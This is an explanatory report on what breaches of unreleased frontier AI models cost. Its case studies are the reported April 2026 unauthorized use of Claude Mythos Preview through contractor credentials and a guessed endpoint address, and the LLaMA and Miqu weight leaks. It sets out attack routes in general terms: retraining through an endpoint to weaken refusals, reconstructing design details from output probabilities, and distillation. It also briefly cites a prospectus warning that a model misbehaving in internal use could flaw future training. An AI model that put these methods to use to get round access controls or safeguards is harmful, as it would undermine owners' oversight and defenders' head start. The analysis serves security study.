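# What a breach costs when it exposes an unreleased frontier AI model

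## What a frontier model is worth and what a breach can expose

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (the GPT models) and Google. Training has two stages. In pretraining, the company feeds a very large body of text through a network of simple calculations and adjusts the numbers in that network until it predicts the text well. In post-training, the company adjusts the same numbers further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results.

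Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, which are stored in a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. Anyone who has that file and enough suitable chips can run, copy and alter the model without the company's knowledge. During training, engineers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so that they don't lose weeks of computation in a crash. A model in training therefore exists as a series of saved versions, with later ones generally more capable than earlier ones.

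Customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They send requests to an endpoint, the network address where a running model accepts requests and returns answers, and the serving infrastructure behind it (machines, software and accounts) does the computation. An intruder might copy the weights, or might only get a credential, such as a password or key, that opens the endpoint. The owner can cancel a credential but can do nothing about a copy of the weights on someone else's disk.

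A model is unreleased as long as it is not open to general use. It may still be in training, finished but used only by the company's own staff, or shared as a preview with chosen partners. Outsiders rarely learn much about internal models, but in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published charts of the company's progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), counted three internal models in the charts, dated August, September and November 2026. None was public, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Partner previews can reach many people. Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing a strong model with organisations that run or defend critical systems, added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries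 in June 2026, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

These stages differ in how exposed the file is. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, points out that during training the weights change constantly and stay within a few tightly managed clusters. Once a model goes into service, a fixed copy sits for long periods in the memory of many machines, often rented and shared with other tenants. So a model in training is harder to reach than one in service, while a partner preview may already have much of a released model's exposure.

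### Three kinds of value

A model is valuable to its owner as intellectual property, and a breach can reduce that value by letting someone else copy it. Jain and colleagues describe weights as months of engineering, data and computing in compact form, which a competitor could run at negligible extra cost. They conclude that theft would eliminate the owner's advantage "entirely". That seems too strong, because the thief would still need chips, could not openly sell the model without inviting a trade secrets lawsuit, and would not get the successor that the owner is probably already training.

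The same model is also used to make decisions. It writes code, sorts applications and advises people who act on the advice, and the main danger in these uses is tampering. An intruder who can change the weights, the training data or the standing instructions sent with each request can change the results for everyone who relies on them, perhaps without anyone noticing for some time. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than twenty leaders in industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments. That is a reason to give less weight to the paper's support for audits, but not to its support for deterrence, which Irregular does not sell.

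Anthropic depends on its own models in this way. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, the company says that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that misbehaviour in internal use could introduce flaws "into our systems or into the training of future models". Anthropic was writing about a model that goes wrong by itself, but an intruder who altered the model could cause damage in the same way.

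Finally, a model is an operational dependency, so other people's work stops when its endpoint does. This can happen without a theft or even an intruder. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), citing the prospectus, recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic suspended all customer access to two models after the US Commerce Department restricted their export, and restored it once the department lifted the restrictions.

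### What a model costs, and how long a lead lasts

Companies rarely publish what a single frontier model cost. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. A rough estimate of the cost assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, that training achieves 40 per cent of this, and that an hour on the chip costs $2. At those rates, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours, and cost about $140 million. The strongest models may well have cost more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them. Vladimir Nesov made this point on the LessWrong forum in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, and considered a case in which the model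 Fable 5.0 took three times as many operations, which would cost about $420 million on the same assumptions.

These sums are small next to the company's finances. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing $141 billion raised from investors, $131 billion of it still on hand, and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing. Most of Anthropic's spending evidently goes to experiments, failed attempts, data, staff, and serving customers rather than the final training run of any one model. A thief who takes the weights gets the result of the research without paying for it.

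Kaplan also holds that recent gains have come more from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same computation, than from added computation. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) compares OpenAI's models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text, and by their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Reinforcement learning after pretraining accounts for much of the difference between these models.

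A small experiment suggests that pretraining has improved mostly through better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of published recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, ten million times fewer than a frontier run of 10<sup>26</sup>, so the ratio may not hold at that scale.

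If methods and data account for most of the progress, much of what a company owns is in its documents, its code and what its staff know, and a thief who takes only the weights does not learn how to make the next model. But a rival who works out the same methods independently would then need less computing than people had assumed, so the owner's lead would be shorter even before a breach.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, provide a measure of how short a frontier model's lead is. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking skills higher, at six to seven months as of October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that lag in July at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025,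 in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Test scores can make the lag look larger than it is. In July AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). By November anyone could download its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI found it comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks. The July and November tests were different, so their scores are not exactly comparable, but a five-month gap is consistent with the estimated lag.

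All these estimates compare models that people outside the company can use. An unreleased model is further ahead by however long its owner has held it back.

### What Anthropic tells investors about theft

According to Zhou's summary of the prospectus, Anthropic says third parties have already tried to copy, extract or reverse-engineer its models, and to distil them, which means training another model on their answers. It expects more attempts. It warns that competitors could launch similar products at lower cost and could reproduce the models' abilities without the safety controls. It also describes weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage, and says that even appearing to have let a foreign state access the technology could bring regulatory action and lost business. Anthropic also acknowledges that third parties have circumvented the controls it uses to try to comply with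 export rules.

Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from being sued later, so they list whatever might happen without giving probabilities. The passages are good evidence of what Anthropic thinks an investor would care about, but not of how likely a theft of weights is.

### What an intruder may get

"Access to the model" can mean very different things. The table runs from the most an intruder can take to the least.

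| What the intruder gets | What it allows | Can the owner end it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Running, copying, altering and passing on the model, with no monitoring by the owner | No |
| The right to retrain the model through the endpoint | Making a private variant with weaker safeguards or new habits | Yes, by closing the account and deleting the variant |
| Detailed output probabilities | Copying abilities efficiently and measuring parts of the design | Yes, but the intruder keeps the data |
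| Ordinary answers | Using the abilities, and collecting examples for distillation | Yes, but the intruder keeps the answers |
| Knowledge that the model exists | Redirecting research, or preparing for the model's arrival | No |

Weights come first in the table because anyone who has them also has everything listed below them, except access to the owner's machines. That person can retrain the model, read every probability it outputs and query it without limit. For the same reason, RAND, an American research institute, built its five security levels around protecting weights.

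Some companies let customers retrain a model without seeing its weights. The customer uploads examples, the company adjusts a copy of the weights to fit them, and the customer gets an endpoint for the adjusted copy. An intruder with this access can weaken the model's refusals using a modest set of examples. If the intruder can also replace the model other people use with the adjusted copy, the breach becomes a case of tampering rather than copying.

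A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. An ordinary answer reveals only the chosen token, at most about 17 bits of information per step, while the full list of probabilities reveals 100,000 numbers. In the usual architecture, the last step multiplies an internal list of *d* numbers by a fixed table of weights, where *d*, the model's internal width, is a few thousand. As a result, the logarithms of the probabilities vary in only about *d* independent directions, however many prompts an intruder tries. Someone who collects enough full lists can count those directions to find *d*, and can reconstruct the final table up to a change of coordinates. This is much harder if the endpoint returns only the few most likely tokens.

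Every paying customer of a released model gets ordinary answers, so an intruder getting them is hardly a breach. With an unreleased model, those answers may be all an intruder wants. An intruder might have one afternoon at the endpoint of an unreleased model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Even if the owner notices and cancels the credential that evening, the intruder still has a list of flaws, which stays valuable until the software's makers fix them. The table ranks access by how much of the model the owner loses control of, but the harm done in a given week can follow a quite different order.

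Knowledge that a model exists matters least of these, though nobody can take it back. Rivals learn from it that a certain ability is achievable and roughly when someone achieved it. Companies seem to think this harms them little, or at least less than openness helps them. Kaplan chose to disclose Anthropic's internal models after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the equivalent curve for OpenAI.

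### Why release status changes the loss

An unreleased model has more lead time to lose than a released one. Its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks) may also be unfinished, since companies do much of that work shortly before a release. The Associated Press reported in *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) that Anthropic told investors its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Missing safeguards matter most when the intruder has only an endpoint, because someone with the weights can strip the safeguards out. Defenders are also unprepared, because software makers have not yet repaired the flaws that the model could find and few outsiders have tested what it can do. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class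 models within six to twelve months. Glasswing's partners have about that long to use their head start, and a theft would shorten it.

The loss is also smaller if the stolen file is an early checkpoint. GPT-4o and o3 show how much can depend on training done after pretraining, and a thief who takes a raw pretrained model must do that training alone, with skill and computing power that most thieves lack. The loss is further limited because an unreleased model has few or no outside users, so if the owner has to shut it down, no hospital or bank loses a service.

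An unreleased model may also be valuable because it speeds up AI research. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and it delegates a growing share of AI development to its models. Its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. The company told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads a study of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR as showing that the company already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. If that reading is right, a rival who stole an internal model could use it to speed up its own research, provided that it had the computing power to run both the model and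 the experiments.

Companies are also keeping finished models back for longer. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. There are good safety reasons for both decisions, but they also keep a valuable file in storage for longer while nobody outside the company has anything like it. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining its next model does not have this side effect, because there is no model to steal yet.

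### The same theft on three dates

A worked example shows how much the date of a theft matters. In this example, a company finishes a model six months before releasing it. The thief takes a complete copy and has the chips to run it. An equally able open-weight model appears *g* months after the release, whether or not the theft happens, where *g* is 4 for general ability and 7 for hacking, in line with Epoch AI's estimates. If the theft happens *t* months after release (negative if before), the lead time lost is *g* − *t* months, or zero once an equal model is free to download.

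If the model is stolen six months before release (*t* = −6), the owner loses 10 months of lead in general ability and 13 in hacking. For the first six of those months, nobody else outside the company can use the model, even by paying. If the theft happens on release day, the loss falls to 4 and 7 months. Anyone can then pay to use the model, but the thief can also alter it and run it without filters, logs or bills. A year after release, a theft takes away no lead, because a model of equal general ability has been free to download for eight months and one equal in hacking for five. The copy still has some value because it may reveal details of the design or training data, and an attacker can practise on it before trying newer models of the same family.

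The weakest assumption is that the copy works immediately. If the thief needs three months to finish an incomplete model, the loss in general ability from a theft six months before release is 7 months instead of 10, still nearly twice the loss from a theft on release day. The lags are also averages over 2026, and a model unusually far ahead of its time would have a larger *g*.

Five questions follow from all this, and they can be put to any breach:

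1. What did the intruder reach: the weights, the right to retrain, probabilities, answers, or only the news that the model existed?
2. How long did the access last?
3. Could the owner end it, and what did the intruder keep afterwards?
4. Which safeguards still applied while the intruder was using the model?
5. How much lead time did the owner lose, or the defenders it was helping?

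## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: outsiders reach a model withheld from the public

In April 2026 a small group of outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because it was so good at breaking into software. They used it through an endpoint and, as far as anyone knows, never had the weights. Their access seems to have lasted about two weeks, at the start of a programme meant to let defenders use the model before attackers could.

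### The leak in March

The model's existence had become public twelve days before Anthropic announced it, through a mistake in how the company stored material for its blog. Anthropic used an external content management system that makes every uploaded file public unless someone marks it as private, and staff had apparently forgotten to mark some. Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March, in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, that anyone who knew how to query the system could fetch close to 3,000 unpublished files without logging in.

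One of them was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos, which Anthropic described there as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Anthropic had finished training the model and planned to offer it to defenders early. The company confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers and blamed the leak on human error. It told Fortune that the files did not involve its core infrastructure, its AI systems or customer data. Five days later, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

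The March leak gave the people who gained access to the model in April a name to look for, though nobody has shown that it helped them. They met in a private Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, the programme for sharing it. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that over a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had also written many exploits (working attacks that use a flaw), nearly always without human guidance.

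Anthropic gave three examples of flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

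Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to release models of the same class eventually, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous answers, and it intended to test these safeguards on a weaker model. In the meantime, eleven launch partners would use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

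The head start is valuable because if defenders find a flaw and release a fix first, an attacker who gets the same model a month later can no longer use that flaw. Once both sides have the model, they race to find the flaws that remain. Anthropic created the head start, but the people who depend on the software get most of the benefit and would suffer most of the harm if it were lost.

Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026), citing Axios, pointed out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects critical systems in the United States, did not have access to the model. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre did.

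### How the group got in

Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, reporting in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that member's legitimate credentials. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group found the model using data from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI systems. They learned from the data how Anthropic had named the addresses of earlier models and guessed that the new one would follow the same pattern.

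Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor data breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. One group of hackers compromised LiteLLM, and another, Lapsus$, used that opening to break into Mercor and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. None of this required anyone to be targeting Mythos. A supplier knew how Anthropic names its addresses, and that information later became useful to someone else.

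Keeping a model's address secret gives little protection. A request to a hosted model normally includes the model's name or address and a credential, and the server should check that the credential is genuine and that its holder may use that model. If the server makes both checks, an outsider who guesses the address still can't use the model. The guess worked here, so presumably the contractor's account could reach more than the job required, or some part of the system did not make both checks.

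Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach "just required a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". He concluded that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture". That is true of controls that consist of a contract and an unpublished address, but not of a server that rejects unauthorized requests. Anthropic could have required its vendors to use such a server.

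### What Anthropic confirmed

In its first statement, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not confirm that the access had happened, name the vendor or give dates.

Most of the detail reported in April came from one unnamed person, though Bloomberg also saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use the model at that moment, but much weaker evidence of when the access began, how many people had it or what they had done with it. The unnamed person may also not have been neutral. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, relays TechCrunch's account that the group relied on the access of a contractor's employee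 whom Bloomberg had interviewed. If that employee was Bloomberg's main source, the assurance that the group did no harm comes from someone who took part.

The same person claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. No one else supported this claim at the time, and Anthropic did not address it in its statement.

Anthropic published more details on 14 August in its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises an incident covered in the report, which began with an outside tip in April. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to write and grade answers for AI training, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key (a credential for programs) and had used models outside their assigned work. This access was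 open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for roughly two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed off the access the same day. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

This is very probably the incident that Bloomberg reported, although The Next Web does not connect the two. Both involve contractors, a vendor's platform and Mythos Preview in April, and the announcement and Bloomberg's story were exactly 14 days apart. Bloomberg's source described one contractor's employee and a guessed address, while Anthropic found several contractors and a flaw that yielded a key. Both accounts could still describe the same events, since intruders do not always know which weakness let them in.

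If it was the same incident, the source was right that the group reached more than one model, though it is unconfirmed whether any of the others was unreleased. The August account would also settle when the access ended. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* on 23 April that the group still had access, but attributed this to Bloomberg's earlier report. Bloomberg's questions to Anthropic may have been the outside tip. In that case, the group lost access to the model on about 21 April, and Anthropic had not noticed the intrusion by itself.

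### What two weeks at the endpoint could yield

The breach probably did almost no harm to Anthropic's intellectual property. The group had no weights to keep after Anthropic cut off its access, and a handful of people making ordinary requests for two weeks can't have collected much material for distillation.

The model's answers were dangerous because someone who already had an account could get working exploits without great skill. The Next Web reported in April that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos to look overnight for flaws that let an attacker run code on a remote machine, and had complete, working exploits by morning.

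Glasswing gives a rough idea of the quantity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. That is about 200 per partner in the eight weeks after the announcement, or 50 in two weeks. The true rate was lower, because some partners had started several weeks before 7 April. Partners also had large security teams, their own source code and free usage, all of which a forum of enthusiasts lacked. But an attacker needs only one useful flaw in a widely used program, so even a small fraction of a partner's output could have been serious.

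Mythos Preview also ran on this path without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's account of the August report, a setting on Anthropic's platforms for contractors had switched those filters off since May 2025, for around 133 million exchanges. The setting also switched off routine logging, so anyone investigating later had to use the raw transcripts. Anthropic then used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the transcripts for harmful biological content, and staff who read a selection found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web describes no comparable search for hacking.

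Anthropic also lost some credibility, regardless of what the group had typed. It was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon about whether it could be trusted to control its own technology, and The Next Web observed that the incident helped officials who thought it could not.

### How much of the lead time the group shared

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, 63 days after 7 April (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). If the group had access for 14 of those days, it had a Mythos-class model for 22 per cent of the period in which only chosen partners were supposed to have one.

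Whether 9 June is the right end date depends on what the public received. Claude Mythos 5, which came out on the same day, was an update of Mythos Preview with better results in cybersecurity, but MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that only those who already had the preview could use it. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, points out. What differs is the safeguards. Anthropic sent sensitive cybersecurity questions put to Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The public therefore got a model of equal or better general ability in June, but Anthropic held back its skill at hacking. (These are the two models that Anthropic suspended later that month.)

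In hacking, defenders kept their lead until attackers could get an equally good model without Anthropic's filters. That had happened by November, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model comparable to Mythos 5. The table uses November as a late end date. It also includes an earlier start date, because some partners already had the preview when Anthropic confirmed its existence in March.

| Period counted as lead time | Length | Share covered by 14 days |
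|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 9 June | 63 days | 22% |
| 26 March to 9 June | 75 days | 19% |
| 7 April to early November | about 210 days | about 7% |

The last row best fits Glasswing's purpose. It may understate the share somewhat, because Mythos Preview was weaker than Mythos 5 and an open-weight model may have caught up with it before November.

The number of days is also a poor measure of what the group could have gained, because the first days are the most dangerous. Suppose the model can find a fixed number of flaws, and defenders repair them at a steady rate until none is left on 9 June. If each flaw counts once for every day it stays open, the first 14 of the 63 days contain 1 − (49/63)², or about 40 per cent, of the total exposure. Real repairs are slower and less even, and they never fix every flaw. Even so, an intruder would find nearly every flaw unrepaired on the first day and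 fewer two months later.

These figures measure an opportunity. If the group never looked for flaws, the defenders lost none of their lead in practice.

### How dangerous was it?

Bloomberg's source said that the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity, and Tom's Hardware reports that the members gave the model simple tasks such as building websites. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, adds some support, because the company found no malicious activity on Mythos or Fable in that period. Anthropic credits its safeguards, but that explanation fits April less well, when outsiders had got round the access controls and at least the biological filters were off. The group's members reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them and cut them off. Fear of detection would do less to restrain a group that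 wanted one set of exploits and didn't mind losing its access afterwards.

Another objection is that the group could have found the same flaws with other models. Tom's Hardware partly agrees, writing that older models can find many of the same bugs, though more slowly and possibly not as well. The article cites no test, and speed matters a good deal when defenders are busy fixing the flaws. Its claim also covers only finding flaws, while Mythos was unusual in turning them into working attacks. For the objection to be strong, open-weight models, which people can use without an owner monitoring them, would have to have been able to do both in April. That is hard to believe, since even in July Kimi K3 scored less than half as well as the top American models at turning a known flaw into an attack. Other models therefore made the access somewhat less valuable, but not worthless.

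Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" that same week. He compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him at greater length, including his concession that some of the safety concerns were real. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor and offered no evidence about what the model could do. His figure is also odd, because the $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was free usage for partners, though they would have to pay once it ran out. In February, OpenAI had classified its own GPT-5.3-Codex as "high capability" for cybersecurity under its safety framework.

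People who had no reason to advertise the model have provided better evidence of its abilities. Mozilla used the preview to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Britain's AI Security Institute saw it complete a simulated 32-step attack, which Jungco notes would usually take human professionals days. In June a US official said that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during an authorised test, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*. Altman could still be right that Anthropic benefited from the alarm. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck made the more practical complaint that the publicity amounted to a challenge to break in. The group got in on the day of the announcement, which fits his view.

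David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, was much more pessimistic. "If some group—some random Discord online forum, got access", he told Fortune, then China had already breached it. He estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies could use the model, which made a leak nearly inevitable. His argument is somewhat persuasive, because a state has more money and patience than a group of hobbyists and could use the same opening. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. A Chinese state-sponsored group had also shown interest in Anthropic's models by using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations in an earlier campaign.

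Still, Lindner was inferring what a state could have done, and had no evidence that one did. The hobbyists had a member inside a contractor, and a foreign service would also have needed an insider or some other way in. No public report since has shown that a state used Mythos Preview. That is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary criminal, because a competent spy would leave few traces, and Anthropic appears to have learned even of the hobbyists from someone else.

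### The five questions

Most of the answers for Mythos Preview depend on the August account describing the same incident as Bloomberg's.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What did the intruders reach? | Answers from Mythos Preview and at least one other model, but no weights | Anthropic; only Bloomberg's source says that other models were unreleased |
| How long did it last? | About two weeks for Mythos Preview, within a path open for several weeks | Anthropic |
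| Could the owner end it, and what did they keep? | Yes, within 90 minutes of the tip; they keep any answers they saved | Anthropic for the timing |
| Which safeguards still applied? | The model's own training; the biological filters were off, and the state of any hacking filters is not public | Anthropic for the biological filters |
| How much lead time was lost? | Outsiders shared roughly 7 to 22 per cent of the defenders' head start, with no known use of it for attacks | Calculation from published dates; Bloomberg's source and Anthropic on misuse |

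## LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024: weights that could not be recalled

The outsiders who used Mythos Preview had only a credential, so Anthropic could end their access within 90 minutes. In two earlier leaks, outsiders got the model weights, and the owners could do very little about it.

### Meta's LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) lists four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta published the code but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved one by one, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. According to the accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most tests.

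On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a torrent, which has no central server to shut down because everyone who downloads the file also sends pieces of it to others. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta did not deny the leak and defended its practice of sharing models with researchers. Meta (2023) gave firmer confirmation on 20 March, when it sent the code-sharing site GitHub a legal notice about a repository that helped people download LLaMA and claimed the model as its property. GitHub applied the notice to that repository and all the copies made from it, 403 in total. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, received a similar request, which osanseviero posted there in *Legal issue(s)*.

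By then people had been building on the weights for more than two weeks. A Google engineer listed the main steps in an internal memo. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo in May, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) identified the engineer as Luke Sernau. The table draws on Sernau's timeline, except for the first row, which comes from gHacks' *Brace for impact*.

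| Date in 2023 | What people did with LLaMA | Equipment or cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Ran the 7-billion version | About 22 gigabytes of graphics memory |
| 12 March | Ran it, too slowly to be useful, on a Raspberry Pi | A computer the size of a bank card |
| 13 March | Retrained it to follow instructions | One gaming graphics card, for a few hours |
| 18 March | Ran it at a practical speed on a MacBook | No graphics card |
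| Late March | Made Vicuna, a chatbot | $300 of training |
| 3 April | Made Koala, which users liked at least as well as ChatGPT more than half the time | $100 of training |

*Runaway LLaMA* recounts that the Stanford University researchers who made the first version of LLaMA that followed instructions held back their weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. This made little difference, because a programmer, Eric Wang, published code for doing the same training at home, and anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could use it.

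### The Mistral model called Miqu, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in most early tests the model equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model the French company Mistral had given away. In some tests it also beat Mistral Medium, which Mistral charged for.

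VentureBeat reported that some users suspected Mistral of leaking the model on purpose. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made it by retraining Meta's Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, and had finished pretraining in September 2023. Mistral may have used the watermark to identify the customer, but the watermark could not stop anyone from using the copy.

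Mensch suggested an edit to miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* page with the comment "Might consider attribution", but did not ask for the files to be removed. They were still there in November 2024.

The largest of the three leaked files is 48.8 gigabytes. At the usual 16 bits per weight, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, so even this file keeps fewer than six bits per weight. This rounding lowers the model's quality somewhat and makes it awkward to retrain. Another user soon converted the numbers back to a 16-bit format, which lets ordinary tools work on the model but does not restore the lost detail.

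Many variants followed. One, described in *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, stacked three overlapping blocks of 40 layers from the original 80 to make a model with 103 billion weights without further training. *sophosympatheia Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 GGUF* reproduces a warning that another variant, Midnight Miqu, descends from leaked weights and is suitable only for personal use. Featherless AI, a commercial host, still listed that variant in May 2026. Its *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (2024) describes the model as optimised for "uncensored roleplaying and storytelling".

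### Why the owners could not get the weights back

Running a model requires its weights, its code and a computer. The owner's filters and logs are on its own servers, so they don't cover copies run elsewhere. In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how it was tracking the spread and misuse of LLaMA (US Senate letter, 2023). Meta could search public websites for copies, but it could not see what people did on their own machines.

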